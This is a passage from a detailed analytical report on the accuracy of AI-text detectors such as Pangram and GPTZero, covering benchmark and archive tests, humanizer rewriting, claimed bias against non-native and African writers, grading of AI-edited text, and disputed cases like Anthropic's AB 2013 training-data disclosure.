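Originality.ai changed in the opposite direction. In the 2025 test it flagged almost no human text but missed a lot of AI text. In the 2026 test it caught nearly all the plain AI text but flagged 19 human passages, 16 of them fiction. The company may have lowered its threshold for flagging text. The choice of fiction may also have mattered, because the novels in the 2025 test all dated from before 2000, and older prose may be easier to recognise as human than a contemporary short story. Both tests were careful,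 yet the false-positive rate was roughly 40 times higher in the second, which is a good reason not to apply an error rate measured on novels or blogs to government reports.

### Short, rewritten and imitated text

About 160 of the passages that Jabarian and Imas collected had fewer than 50 words. Among these, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews, while GPTZero wrongly flagged 3.0% and 3.3%. Originality.ai did not score some of these texts because they were too short. GPTZero missed 44% of the very short news passages by Claude Opus 4 and Pangram missed 22%, but these rates probably come from only nine passages, since every figure for short news items is a multiple of one ninth.

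Detectors have improved on short passages too. The blogger Jack Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, quotes company figures for Pangram 4 that give a false-positive rate of about 0.02% and a false-negative rate of about 1.5% on texts of 50 to 99 words. Even so, a detector's result will be less reliable for a single paragraph of a report than for the whole chapter.

Rewriting software had a much larger effect. Jabarian and Imas put all their AI passages through a commercial program that rewrites AI text to make it seem human, then ran the detectors again. GPTZero had missed 0% to 7% of the original passages, depending on the genre and the model, but it missed 26% to 77% after the rewriting. Originality.ai missed 2% to 21%, and Pangram never missed more than 5%.

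GPTZero's own 2026 paper, by contrast, found that GPTZero caught far more rewritten text than Pangram did. Both results could be right, because the two tests used different versions of the detectors and rewriting software changes too. Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race and recommend regular public audits, similar to bank stress tests. Until somebody runs such audits, a miss rate for rewritten text applies only to the detector version and rewriting program tested.

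Rewriting can also damage the content. One sample passage was a news story about a training bill for North Dakota legislators, which the state's Senate had voted down. The rewritten version cited "a recent court loss" instead. A reader who knew the subject might notice an error like that in an official report before a detector flagged the style.

Imitation is more worrying for anyone who checks reports. When Epoch AI had the models copy an author's style, the three detectors missed 24% to 29% of the scientific passages and 1% to 5% of the fiction. Of the genres in that test, scientific papers are the closest to official reports. Scientists may write within such narrow conventions that a model has little individual style to get wrong, and the same could be true of civil servants. An official who asks a chatbot to match the department's usual style might unintentionally make the text harder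 to detect.

Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations and 12% of Claude's, but these single-model rates are less precise because each comes from only 33 passages. Epoch AI counted "Mixed" results as misses because an AI had written every word of the imitations. If it had counted them as catches, Pangram would have missed 6.1% of the imitations instead of 10.1%, and GPTZero would have missed 8.8% instead of 10.8%.

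Missing AI-written text makes a detector's clean results less reliable but hardly affects how far to trust its flags. Suppose half of a group of reports are AI-written, and a detector misses a quarter of those but never flags a human-written one. One in five of the reports it clears will then be AI-written.

In all these tests the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. *Synthetic Sources* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested detectors on AI text that other people had published. Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes in a standard check on 200 human and 200 AI texts. The researchers then collected 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-generated material, and both detectors classified about 30% of them as human.

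If an AI wrote all 105 articles, a detector that scored perfectly on benchmark texts missed 30% of them. Allaham and Diakopoulos consider that assumption reasonable but could not confirm it. The number of disagreements between the detectors implies that both classified 23 articles as human-written. Those 23 may contain a kind of AI text that neither detector can recognise, or people may have written them. So 30% is better treated as an upper estimate of the false-negative rate on these websites than as a measurement of it.

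### The archive test

An archive test runs a detector only on text written before ChatGPT was released, so every flag is an error. The moderator who scanned 45 old books ran this kind of test. It cannot measure how often a detector misses AI text, because the archive contains none. Its advantages over a benchmark are that the tester can use exactly the kind of writing in question and that an outsider can run it without anyone's cooperation.

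The most informative archive test so far is in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which examined 7,462 applications submitted between 2020 and 2025 to an American master's programme in public policy. Each application included at least five essays, most of them 250 to 500 words long. The 2022 deadline was December 1, one day after ChatGPT was released, so the researchers treated the essays from 2020 to 2022 as human-written. They used GPTZero, which gave them free access to its software, and Pangram as a second detector.

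The table shows the share of these older essays that the detectors flagged and the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay. The ranges cover the three years.

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence only | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
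| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Error rates for a plain "AI" verdict are low, though not as low as the companies advertise. They are far higher if "Mixed" counts as AI. In 2022, Pangram labeled 2.8% of essays "AI" or "Mixed". At that error rate, if one essay in ten contained AI text and the detector caught 90% of those, more than one flag in five would be wrong. Newspapers that report a "Mixed" verdict as evidence of AI use are relying on these detectors' least dependable label.

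In Epoch AI's test, neither Pangram nor GPTZero returned a "Mixed" verdict on any of the 495 human passages, although about seven would be expected at the lowest Pangram rate reported here. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Epoch AI used a later version of Pangram, and its passages were by well-known writers whose work had mostly been edited. The applicants were ordinary professionals and students writing about their careers, and they are probably more like the people who draft reports.

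The rates for applicants also bear on the problem of many windows. If a detector's errors were independent, an error rate of 2.8% per essay would give about 13% of applicants at least one false flag in five essays. The actual figure was 11.9%, and the other years are similarly close, so false flags clustered only slightly by author in this test. This weakens the worry that a detector will repeatedly flag an author with a stiff style, although the chapters of a report have more in common (a template, an editor, a subject) than five essays on different questions.

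Isley and colleagues discovered by accident that leftover formatting and other stray text can change a detector's verdict. Converting the essays from their original files had left formatting marks, headers and copies of the essay questions in the text. After the researchers removed these, 1,015 essays (2.7% of the total) received a different label, including 865 that changed from AI to something else. Some of those 865 essays date from after 2022, so an AI may have written parts of them, but the material whose removal changed the labels was not the applicants' prose. An outsider who uploads a government PDF without cleaning the text risks the same problem.

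Both detectors' rates were a little higher in 2022 than in the two years before. A few applicants may have used ChatGPT on the day it was released, or an earlier language model. Isley and colleagues assume that the number was negligible. If it was not, the detectors did slightly better than the table suggests.

An archive test also needs reliable dates. Whitcomb describes an academic who complained in October 2026 that Pangram had flagged papers from 2016. Other users traced the flag to an abstract of about 200 words on a philosophy website, and Whitcomb doubts that the abstract is that old. Epoch AI avoided such disputes by checking every passage against an archived copy.

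Testing a detector on old texts can make it look more accurate than it is, because it may have been trained on those same texts, labelled as human. This is more likely with Pangram, because the company collects human texts that its detector got wrong and trains on them. Unpublished writing avoids this problem. The admissions essays, for example, were confidential, so they are unlikely to be in any training set. Whitcomb also ran Pangram on two unreleased science fiction novels of about 35,000 words each, written years before ChatGPT, and it flagged nothing. Pangram could not have trained on the novels, but they cover only one author's style, as Whitcomb acknowledges.

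### Non-native English and African writers

The charge that detectors discriminate goes back to *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and four colleagues. They tested seven widely used detectors, which wrongly flagged over 61% of the essays by non-native speakers and almost none of those by native speakers, according to *Catching the wrong students* (2026), an article from HEPI, a British higher education think tank. The sample was small, with 91 non-native essays according to johanosteyn's *The Students Writing in Their Third Language Were the Ones the Algorithm Flagged*, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

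People writing in a second language tend to use shorter sentences, a smaller vocabulary and fewer idioms. This makes their prose easy for a language model to predict, so a detector based on perplexity easily mistakes it for AI text. Detectors have changed since Liang's paper came out in July 2023, and GPTZero stopped using perplexity a few months later. In *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?*, the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty (2026) accepts that the finding may have been true in 2023 but calls it "ludicrous" as a claim about 2026.

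Detectors that use a newer method could still be biased against non-native speakers, because a classifier trained mostly on native speakers' writing could wrongly flag unfamiliar English. The admissions essays are the best evidence that this has not happened on a large scale. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than Americans, or people who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests more often than those who had not. But there were few errors overall, so a modest difference between the groups would have been hard to see.

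In a larger test of its own, Pangram ran version 4 on 25,996 student essays from the PERSUADE 2.0 collection, many by pupils still learning English, and reports that it flagged none. By the rule of three, that would put the overall false-positive rate below about 1 in 8,700. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, finds the perfect score suspicious. Bender writes that researchers in the field know a flawless result usually means something is wrong with the test, such as test texts that were also in the training data. Bender also objects that some of Pangram's case studies report only false positives and others only false negatives, since a program that never flags anything would pass the first kind.

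The second objection, that the program might flag nothing, is weaker here because Pangram also reports that version 4 caught 998 of 1,000 texts by Gemini 3.8 Flash. The worry about training data is harder to dismiss, because only the company can inspect its training set. For this reason, the confidential admissions essays are more persuasive evidence than the much larger collection of student essays.

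Public dispute over bias resumed in 2026, after literary agents withdrew a crime novel by the Nigerian writer Jerry Falade from a sale reportedly worth over $2 million. The agents said they could no longer authenticate how the book had developed. Falade denied using AI and said racial bias had shaped the response. In August, Timi Olagunju discussed the wider question of bias in *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* (Pan-African Review, 2026).

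Olagunju argues that teachers in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and other former British colonies have long rewarded correctness, formal composition and clear structure. A Nigerian may write "whilst" or "kindly", or construct a long, balanced sentence, because that was considered good English at school. Olagunju thinks detectors and American editors are liable to mistake this careful prose for a chatbot's. In the essay, Olagunju cites Liang's findings but concedes that newer tools may perform differently, and concludes that nobody should lose a contract or a degree because of a detector score alone and that a fair inquiry would look at drafts and document histories.

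Whitcomb reports that Pangram flagged Olagunju's essay as 100% AI-generated. This settles very little, because one would expect the same result if an AI had written the essay or if Olagunju is right about how detectors treat formal African English.

The blogger Cremieux found a better way to separate the two explanations. If Pangram mistakes formal African English for AI writing, it should also flag the magazine's older articles. According to Whitcomb, Cremieux ran it on 150 articles from before 2024, and it flagged none. The share of flagged articles began to rise in 2024 and rose sharply in 2025 and 2026.

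Pangram flagged none of the 150 articles, which is strong evidence against a large bias. If it wrongly flagged 61% of such writing, as the detectors of 2023 did with essays by non-native speakers, it would have flagged about 90 of them. Some of the articles may date from 2023, when ChatGPT was already available, but with no articles flagged, no false positive could have been mistaken for a correct detection. The later rise is also hard to explain by colonial schooling, because that schooling did not change in 2024.

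The test cannot exclude a small bias. Zero flags in 150 articles is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 2%, about 200 times the rate Pangram advertises. The articles also all come from one magazine, whose contributors are presumably fluent writers with an editor, so the result may not hold for a student in Nairobi or the staff of a ministry in Lagos. The test also can't establish who wrote Olagunju's essay or Falade's novel.

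Cremieux considered whether Pangram had trained on the old articles. Max Spero, the company's chief executive, said it had not. Whitcomb believes him, and there is no particular reason to doubt him, but nobody outside the company can check. A developer that gathers millions of web pages might also have copies of some articles without knowing it. Unpublished essays written by African writers before 2022 would be a cleaner test.

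After Pangram flagged a prize-winning 2026 story by a Zimbabwean writer, Chakrabarty ran the detector on two stories the same writer had published in 2018 and 2021. It rated both as fully human. If the writer's ordinary style had caused the flag, Pangram should have flagged the older stories too. But two stories are a small sample, and the writer's style may have changed. Chakrabarty also wondered whether the writer had used Grammarly, an editing program that now runs on generative AI, for the final polish.

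In the 2025 admissions round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of American ones. Its error rates on the older essays showed no such gap, so most of the difference must come from real AI use. But GPTZero also labels human drafts rewritten by AI as "AI", and people who write in a second language have more reason to ask for that kind of help. A detector could therefore be equally accurate for both groups and still flag one far more often, and some of the people it flags will have worked out every argument themselves.

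### Untested genres, languages and lengths

None of these tests included a report by a government, a consultancy or a company. The nearest substitutes are résumés and scientific papers. Detectors made almost no errors on résumés but missed about a quarter of the scientific passages in which an AI imitated an author. Olagunju lists civil servants, who "write in an official register", among the people whose work requires predictable prose. No one has yet published an archive test of their writing, although their reports are public and dated.

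The texts were also in English. Many governments publish in other languages, and some then use AI to translate reports that people wrote. A low false-positive rate on American admissions essays is a poor guide to how a detector would treat a French original or its English translation. Format is another gap, because most official reports are published as PDFs. Allaham and Diakopoulos later ran Pangram on thousands of web pages that chatbots had cited, but their software could not extract text from PDFs.

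The longest AI texts in the tests were imitation novel excerpts averaging about 1,000 words. Whitcomb's novels and the scanned books are as long as a real report, but humans wrote all of them, so they can't show how often detectors miss AI text. No test used a report-length document written partly by AI, such as an 80-page report with one chapter by an AI and the rest by five officials.

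## Tests on text that people and AI wrote together

A consultant may draft a chapter of an official report, a civil servant may rewrite half of it, ChatGPT may smooth the language, and a translation program may turn the result into English. Most AI use in writing is mixed in this way. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about two-thirds of the requests for help with writing, users asked the chatbot to change their own text, for example by editing or translating it.

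If an official writes one chapter and a chatbot writes the next, each sentence has one author and a detector can look for the boundary. If a chatbot paraphrases a chapter the official wrote, every sentence combines the official's ideas with the chatbot's wording. Such text has no boundary, as Thai and colleagues point out, and labelling each sentence "human" or "AI" makes little sense.

### One paragraph in three versions

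Suppose an official writes this (invented) paragraph for a report on a town's buses:

> The council ran 14 free bus days last winter. Ridership went up on nine of them, but we can't say how much of that was due to the free fare, because four of the nine were in the school holidays. The operators want to do it again. We think somebody should fix the passenger count first.

The official asks a chatbot to improve the grammar and flow without changing the meaning:

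> The council ran 14 free bus days last winter. Ridership rose on nine of them, but it is unclear how much of the increase the free fares caused, because four of the nine days fell in the school holidays. The operators would like to repeat the scheme. We recommend improving the passenger count first.

A colleague gives the chatbot only five notes (14 free days, ridership up on nine, four of those in the holidays, operators want a repeat, fix the count first) and asks for a paragraph:

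> Last winter's free bus initiative, delivered across 14 days, offered valuable insights into how fares shape travel behaviour. Ridership increased on nine of these days, highlighting the potential of free travel. However, four coincided with school holidays, underscoring the need for caution. While operators are keen to repeat the initiative, a more robust approach to passenger counting will be essential first.

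All three versions contain the same facts and the same recommendation, though the generated paragraph also claims "valuable insights" that nobody at the council mentioned. Whether a flag on the polished or the generated paragraph is an error depends on the rule in force:

| Rule | Flag on the polished paragraph | Flag on the generated paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use | Correct | Correct |
| AI may polish the language | Error | Correct |
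| AI may write the prose if people supply the facts and recommendations | Error | Error |

Dycke and colleagues list seven definitions of AI-generated text. Some depend on who produced the words, counted by document, passage or sentence. Others depend on what the writer asked the AI to do, whether the AI supplied the main ideas, or how closely the text resembles other human writing. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) recommends keeping separate records, which outside parties don't have, of how a text was produced and how anyone checked it. The paper separates the two because people may review an AI draft carefully or publish a human draft unread.

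### Polished peer reviews

Some scientific conferences let peer reviewers polish their reviews with AI but not generate them. To find out whether detectors could enforce such a rule, Saha and colleagues started with 3,499 reviews that scientists had written by 2017. They had AI models polish these reviews, expand key points taken from them, or write new reviews from the paper and the conference's guidelines. The full collection came to 50,156 reviews. The table gives the share that each detector labelled "AI" in the harder part of the test, which used five AI models and at least four prompts for each kind of review:

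| How the review came about | Pangram 3.0 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and AI polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| AI expanded a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| AI wrote it from the paper and guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Pangram would therefore probably label a text like the generated bus paragraph "AI", if it were long enough to test, and probably would not label one like the polished paragraph "AI". But its 3.1% rate of labelling polished text "AI" is about 300 times the false-positive rate it advertises for human text. Suppose an AI wrote 100 of 1,000 short documents, and people wrote the other 900 and had AI polish them. At these rates, Pangram would label 97 of the AI-written documents and 28 of the polished ones "AI". Only 78% of those labels would be right, compared with 99.9% if it mislabelled polished documents at the advertised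 rate.

The detectors labelled the other polished reviews differently. Pangram labelled 75% of all the polished reviews "Human" and 22% "Mixed", while GPTZero labelled about 86% "Mixed" and 10.5% "Human".

The reviews that AI expanded from key points are hard to classify. The points averaged 163 words and the finished reviews 679, so the AI supplied most of the words, but a person had read the paper and judged it. Saha and colleagues accept that "mixed" describes these reviews best, although they count them as violations when scoring the detectors. Pangram labelled only 5.8% of them "Mixed". Likewise, when a detector labels a ministry's report "AI", officials may still have done the analysis and given a chatbot their notes.

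Polishing can also change a text more than the writer intended. Models often added new content if the prompt included the paper under review, set a generous word limit or lacked an instruction to preserve the content. In one example from Saha and colleagues, the polished version recommended rejecting the paper, but the original passage they print did not. Pangram labelled about 20% of reviews polished with such loose prompts as "AI". An official who uploads the background documents and asks a chatbot to "improve this section" could easily get the same result.

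Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion from Grammarly's proofreader on 100 human reviews, and Pangram labelled 89 "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". They also translated reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese with one program and back into English with another. Pangram labelled at least 1% of these "AI" for every combination of language and program, and 4.5% for one. Emi and colleagues report that in a company test, the next version of Pangram flagged one of 600 academic texts (0.17%) that had been through Google Translate. Saha and colleagues translated each text twice, so their error rates may be higher than the rate for a report that a program translated once.

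### Rewritten abstracts

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) report far higher figures in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 of them from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract and also wrote a new one from the full article. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as a flag:

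| Version | Pangram 3.2, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram 3.2, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| AI rewrote the abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| AI wrote a new abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

Karr and colleagues call the rewriting a "light" edit and treat it as a stand-in for the help that academic guidelines allow. By that standard, Pangram's false-positive rate on the older rewritten abstracts was 64.4%. If rewritten abstracts count as AI text instead, the same scores mean that Pangram correctly caught 64.4% and missed 35.6%. The paper gives both figures.

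The edits don't seem especially light, because Gemini was prompted to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, without being limited to grammar. Saha and colleagues, by contrast, told the models to preserve the content, discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original, and counted only the label "AI" as a flag. If version 3.2 used the same scale as version 3.3, where 0.5 separates light from moderate AI assistance, Karr and colleagues counted some texts as flagged that Pangram would have called AI-assisted. Their study is good evidence that Pangram detects rewriting, but weak evidence that it mistakes corrected grammar for AI authorship.

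The detectors in this study also often disagreed on edited text. Pangram flagged 80.1% of the recent rewritten abstracts and GPTZero flagged 48.5%, so they disagreed on at least 31.6% of them. Across all the originals and AI versions, their Cohen's kappa was 0.50 for the older group and 0.54 for the recent one, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had hardly disagreed on the plain human and plain AI text in Epoch AI's test.

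The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret because some authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts but only 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across disciplines. Yet neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in political science and theology. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate for those subjects is below about 2%, unless the detectors had trained on the same abstracts. Greater AI use in these fields is therefore a more likely explanation for the difference than their prose style.

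Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing is riskier than deliberate evasion. After they ran the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a humanizer, the detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them. Saha and colleagues used a humanizer from the same company on fully AI-written reviews, and Pangram still labelled 92.8% of them "AI" or "Mixed". The detector and the humanizer may both have changed between the tests. Humanizing can also increase the risk for honest writers. When Saha and colleagues put polished human reviews through the humanizer, the share that GPTZero labelled "AI" rose from 3% to 65.6%.

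### Texts with a complete history

In both studies, a model rewrote a finished text in a single pass. Dycke and colleagues object that people don't write with AI that way. They had 99 people write short texts in an editor where an AI model could continue or revise a passage. The editor logged every change and every prompt. After removing texts with long passages pasted from elsewhere, they had 362 texts averaging 459 words, including 95 written without AI.

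On average, AI wrote half of each text, and authorship switched between person and AI 23 times, or about every 20 words. Pangram's resolution is about 75 words, which is too coarse to separate such short passages. People writing a report over several months may work in larger blocks, but a chapter that an official revised sentence by sentence with a chatbot would pose the same problem.

The researchers first counted a text as AI-generated if AI had produced at least half of it. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of AI-generated texts that a detector catches with the share of flagged texts that are AI-generated. A perfect detector scores 1. Pangram scored 0.93 and GPTZero 0.91, but Pangram flagged 15.5% of the texts that counted as human, and GPTZero flagged 11.5%.

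The test's definitions of human text and of a flag probably account for most of the gap between those rates and the near-zero rates on purely human text. A text that was 40% AI counted as human, and any verdict except "Human" counted as a flag. The published scores imply that about 148 texts counted as human and that Pangram flagged about 23 of them. Around 53 of the 148 contained some AI text, so all 23 flags could have been on texts that AI had partly written.

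Dycke and colleagues then tested the detectors on the same texts under different definitions of AI-generated text. When they labeled each sentence by who had produced it, Pangram's F1 score was 0.85 and GPTZero's was 0.87. When they counted an AI-produced sentence as AI-generated only if the writer had asked for more than polishing, both scores fell to about 0.25. When they counted it only if it answered the prompt directly or contributed a key idea or argument, the scores were about 0.44. The detectors did badly under the last two definitions because, like an outside party, they had the sentences but not the prompts.

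Test results also depend on the minimum share of AI text used as the cut-off. For an older detector based on word probabilities, varying this cut-off between 10% and 50% changed the F1 score by at least 0.07 on these texts and by as much as 0.8 on another collection.

### How Pangram grades AI editing

Pangram's grades rest on EditLens, a method that Thai and colleagues, most of whom work for the company, developed. They took human texts from before 2022 and had three AI models edit them, using a set of 303 instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to adding detail. A separate program converted each original and its edited version into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured the distance d between the two lists. It is 0 if the texts are identical. They rescaled the distance as

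score = (d − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

with every distance below 0.03 scored as 0 and every distance above 0.15 as 1. A distance of 0.09, for example, gives a score of 0.5. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict how much editing had taken place from the edited text alone. When Pangram grades a report, it is therefore estimating the distance to an original that it has never had, and that may not exist.

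Both limits involve judgement. The researchers picked 0.03 after looking at edits that seemed too small to matter, and 0.15 because it best separated fully AI-generated texts from the most heavily edited human ones. A human text that AI has edited past 0.15 is labelled fully AI-generated in training, even if a person supplied every idea. To check the measure, three experienced annotators compared 100 pairs of edited texts and chose the more heavily AI-edited text in each. Agreement among the annotators and the measure was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is decent but leaves room for dispute over individual texts.

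Thai and colleagues argue that a single yes-or-no verdict can't suit both a professor who allows AI proofreading and one who bans AI altogether. With a graded score, each can choose a cut-off. On texts that AI had polished to different degrees, Pangram's older detector almost always gave a score near 0 or 1, while EditLens gave higher scores to more heavily polished texts. EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero. The test texts were produced by the same procedure as the training texts, though with different editing instructions. EditLens did somewhat worse on emails and on text from an AI model it hadn't been trained on.

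### Independent tests of the grades

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) tested a small, free version of EditLens in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. Three AI models edited 980 human texts in many different ways, which produced 273,420 edited versions. The correct label for every one was "edited":

| Purpose of the edit | Labelled human | Labelled edited | Labelled AI-generated |
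|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 41.7% | 57.3% | 1.1% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.7% | 75.2% | 20.1% |
| Adding detail | 3.9% | 65.0% | 31.1% |
| Clarity | 2.9% | 59.6% | 37.5% |
| All edits | 5.2% | 67.8% | 27.0% |

The grades rose with the amount of editing. EditLens labelled 0.1% of the texts "AI-generated" when less than a fifth of the wording had changed, and 38.6% when 60% to 80% had changed. The grades also depended on which model did the editing. When the models had the same instructions, EditLens labelled 40.4% of the texts edited by Meta's Llama "AI-generated", compared with 11.5% of those edited by OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The overall figure of 27% is probably too high for ordinary polishing, because the AI had changed more than 40% of the wording in 88% of the texts. Pangram's commercial detector may also do better than this free version.

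A more basic criticism is that AI editing may not be a weaker form of AI generation. Shan and colleagues found that AI-generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and used its words more evenly. AI editing made a text's vocabulary only slightly more varied and its use of words less even. A simple formula based on 14 such features separated edited from generated text with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for EditLens. EditLens was better at separating edited from human text, with an AUROC of 0.97 compared with 0.80 for the formula. Averaging the two methods' scores gave an AUROC of 0.99 for edited against generated text and 0.94 for edited against human text, so detectors could probably get much better at telling an AI-edited report from an AI-generated one.

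A single score also doesn't show how AI editing is distributed across a text. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) developed a rival detector in *MixDetect*, and they calculate the amount of AI editing by multiplying the share of words changed by the average size of the change. A text that AI polished lightly throughout, changing 80% of the words by an average of 0.25, gets 0.2. A text with a few heavily rewritten sentences, in which AI changed 25% of the words by an average of 0.8, also gets 0.2. Pangram reduces this problem in long reports by scoring each window separately, but those scores still don't show how the editing is distributed within a window.

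The score also doesn't show who wrote the first draft. Thai and colleagues found that when people edited AI text, the EditLens score fell in 88.9% of cases, by 0.33 on average. A chatbot's draft that officials have revised thoroughly could therefore get the same score as an official's draft that a chatbot has revised. The public would probably care more about who wrote the first draft than about how much it was edited. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) describes an experimental detector that sorts texts into four classes by who created them and who edited them. It uses the structure of the argument to infer the creator and the phrasing to infer the editor, and it outperformed 12 other methods in the researchers' own tests.

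There is little evidence on the newer commercial versions. Pangram made its "Lightly AI-Assisted" label less sensitive in version 3.1, so it should now label more AI-polished text as human. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026), Pangram 3.3.2 labelled as mixed only one of 25 human texts that GPT-5.5 had lightly edited. That is reassuring for someone who used AI to tidy their wording, but it means that a "Human" label does not rule out such help.

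*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* describes a trial of Pangram 4.1 on a 2024 magazine article that openly included passages by ChatGPT. Pangram rated the article 93% human, and some of the ChatGPT passages were in segments it labelled human with high confidence. In other trials, identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed. These are single cases, so they can't establish an error rate, but they are a reason not to quote a sentence from a report as "AI-written" just because it falls inside a flagged passage.

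The grades are also useful only if the people who run the detector don't merge them. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used Pangram 3.3 and counted every window not labelled "Human Written" towards a book's AI score. It classed a book as having "substantial AI text" if more than 25% of its windows counted. By that rule, a report that officials wrote themselves could be classed the same way if they used AI to correct the grammar and Pangram therefore labelled 30 of its 100 windows "Lightly AI-Assisted".

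## Published documents whose prose was flagged

Researchers in a controlled test know who wrote every text, but people who flag a published document usually find out only if the author admits using AI or an inquiry obtains the chat logs. An inquiry obtained such logs in only the first of the eight cases in the table.

| Text | Why people suspected AI | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles by Dartmouth's provost | Pangram flags | He admitted using AI for language and clarity | Confirmed: chat logs show AI use |
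| A 2019 book by Janelle Shane | A flag from one detector | Denied | Denied, and the date supports her |
| A writing sample by Sally McGraw | Flags from several detectors | Denied | Denied, never settled |
| A prize-winning story by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza | A Pangram flag | Denied | Denied, never settled |
| Virginia Dignum's book on AI | Alleged fabricated references and other signs | She denied fabricating references | Denied, misconduct case dismissed |
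| Anthropic's training-data disclosure | A Pangram flag, layout, wording | None on record in the article that raised it | Open |
| A papal encyclical on AI | Pangram flags on some passages, punctuation, wording | A Catholic writer denied it | Open |
| Deloitte's report for Wellington City Council | A remark by the mayor | Deloitte had said it uses AI tools "where appropriate" | Open, with no detector named |

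### Anthropic's training-data disclosure

Johnston put the chance that a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic was AI-generated at 99.99%. Anthropic published it under AB 2013, a California law that requires AI companies to describe their training data, including where it came from, how much there is and when they collected it. Johnston recognised the habits of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in the document. It had many headings, and bulleted lists with bold labels. The headings were dark blue and the subtitles light grey italics, a colour scheme Johnston had often seen in Word documents made by Claude.

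Johnston ran Anthropic's AB 2013 training data documentation through Pangram, which rated it 100% AI-generated. The PDF's title, "[DRAFT] ACP - AB 2013 Training Data Documentation", was another clue. Johnston found a third by giving Claude the text of the law and asking for a deliberately vague policy for an imaginary AI company. Some phrases in Claude's response were nearly identical to Anthropic's.

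The article doesn't give the date of the disclosure, so it is unclear how long the discovery took. It also doesn't give the version of Pangram, and it contains no comment from Anthropic, so the flag is unconfirmed.

Pangram analyses only the text, so the colour scheme is separate evidence, though ordinary Word templates also have blue headings. The bulleted lists are weaker evidence, because Pangram warns that they can cause false positives. "[DRAFT]" suggests only that somebody forgot to change the title, which also happens when people write without AI. Johnston guesses that "ACP" means Agent Communication Protocol, a term from AI software, but lawyers also use it for "attorney-client privileged". That seems likelier on a draft about legal compliance, and would suggest that a legal department had handled the document.

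Johnston did not print the matching phrases, which makes them less convincing. Any two responses to the same law will repeat its terms, and both may use the industry's stock phrases. OpenAI and xAI have also published disclosures under AB 2013, so anyone could check them for the same wording. Johnston calls those two "seemingly human-authored" but gives no Pangram scores for them. If Pangram rated them human, the genre would be a less likely cause of the flag on Anthropic's disclosure.

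Johnston's 99.99% mistakes the chance that Pangram clears a human-written text for the chance that a flagged text is AI-written. The two happen to match if the chance of AI authorship was 50% before the test and Pangram misses 10% of AI texts. But the advertised error rate may not hold for a legal disclosure full of bullet points. If the false-positive rate is 1% and the chance of AI authorship was only 10% before the test, the probability that the flagged text is AI-written falls to 90.9%.

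Even at 90.9%, AI is by far the more likely source of the wording. But Johnston's figure was the chance that AI had "fully generated" the disclosure, which is a larger claim. Anthropic's lawyers could have gathered the facts, written notes and had Claude turn them into prose. In tests by Saha and colleagues, Pangram labelled peer reviews "AI" nearly as often when AI had expanded them from a person's notes as when AI had written them without notes. At those rates, a flag would shift the odds that AI wrote without notes, rather than from them, by only about 5%.

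Johnston argues that a score of 100% indicates little careful prompting or editing, because Pangram often misses at least part of a text when a person has edited it or put many facts in the prompt. Thai and colleagues found that human editing usually lowers the score, but the result for peer reviews suggests that filling the prompt with human notes does little to prevent a flag.

### What the disclosure left out

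Johnston's more serious complaint is that the disclosure tells the public almost nothing. Readers can check most of this against the law without knowing who wrote the text:

| AB 2013 asks for | Anthropic's answer | Johnston's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The number of data points, in general ranges if necessary | "billions of tokens", including images and multimedia | Too low by a factor of 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
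| The period in which the company collected the data | It varies, and each model's system card gives it | The card for Claude Opus 4.7 does not |
| The dates when the company first used the datasets | None | The system card has none either |
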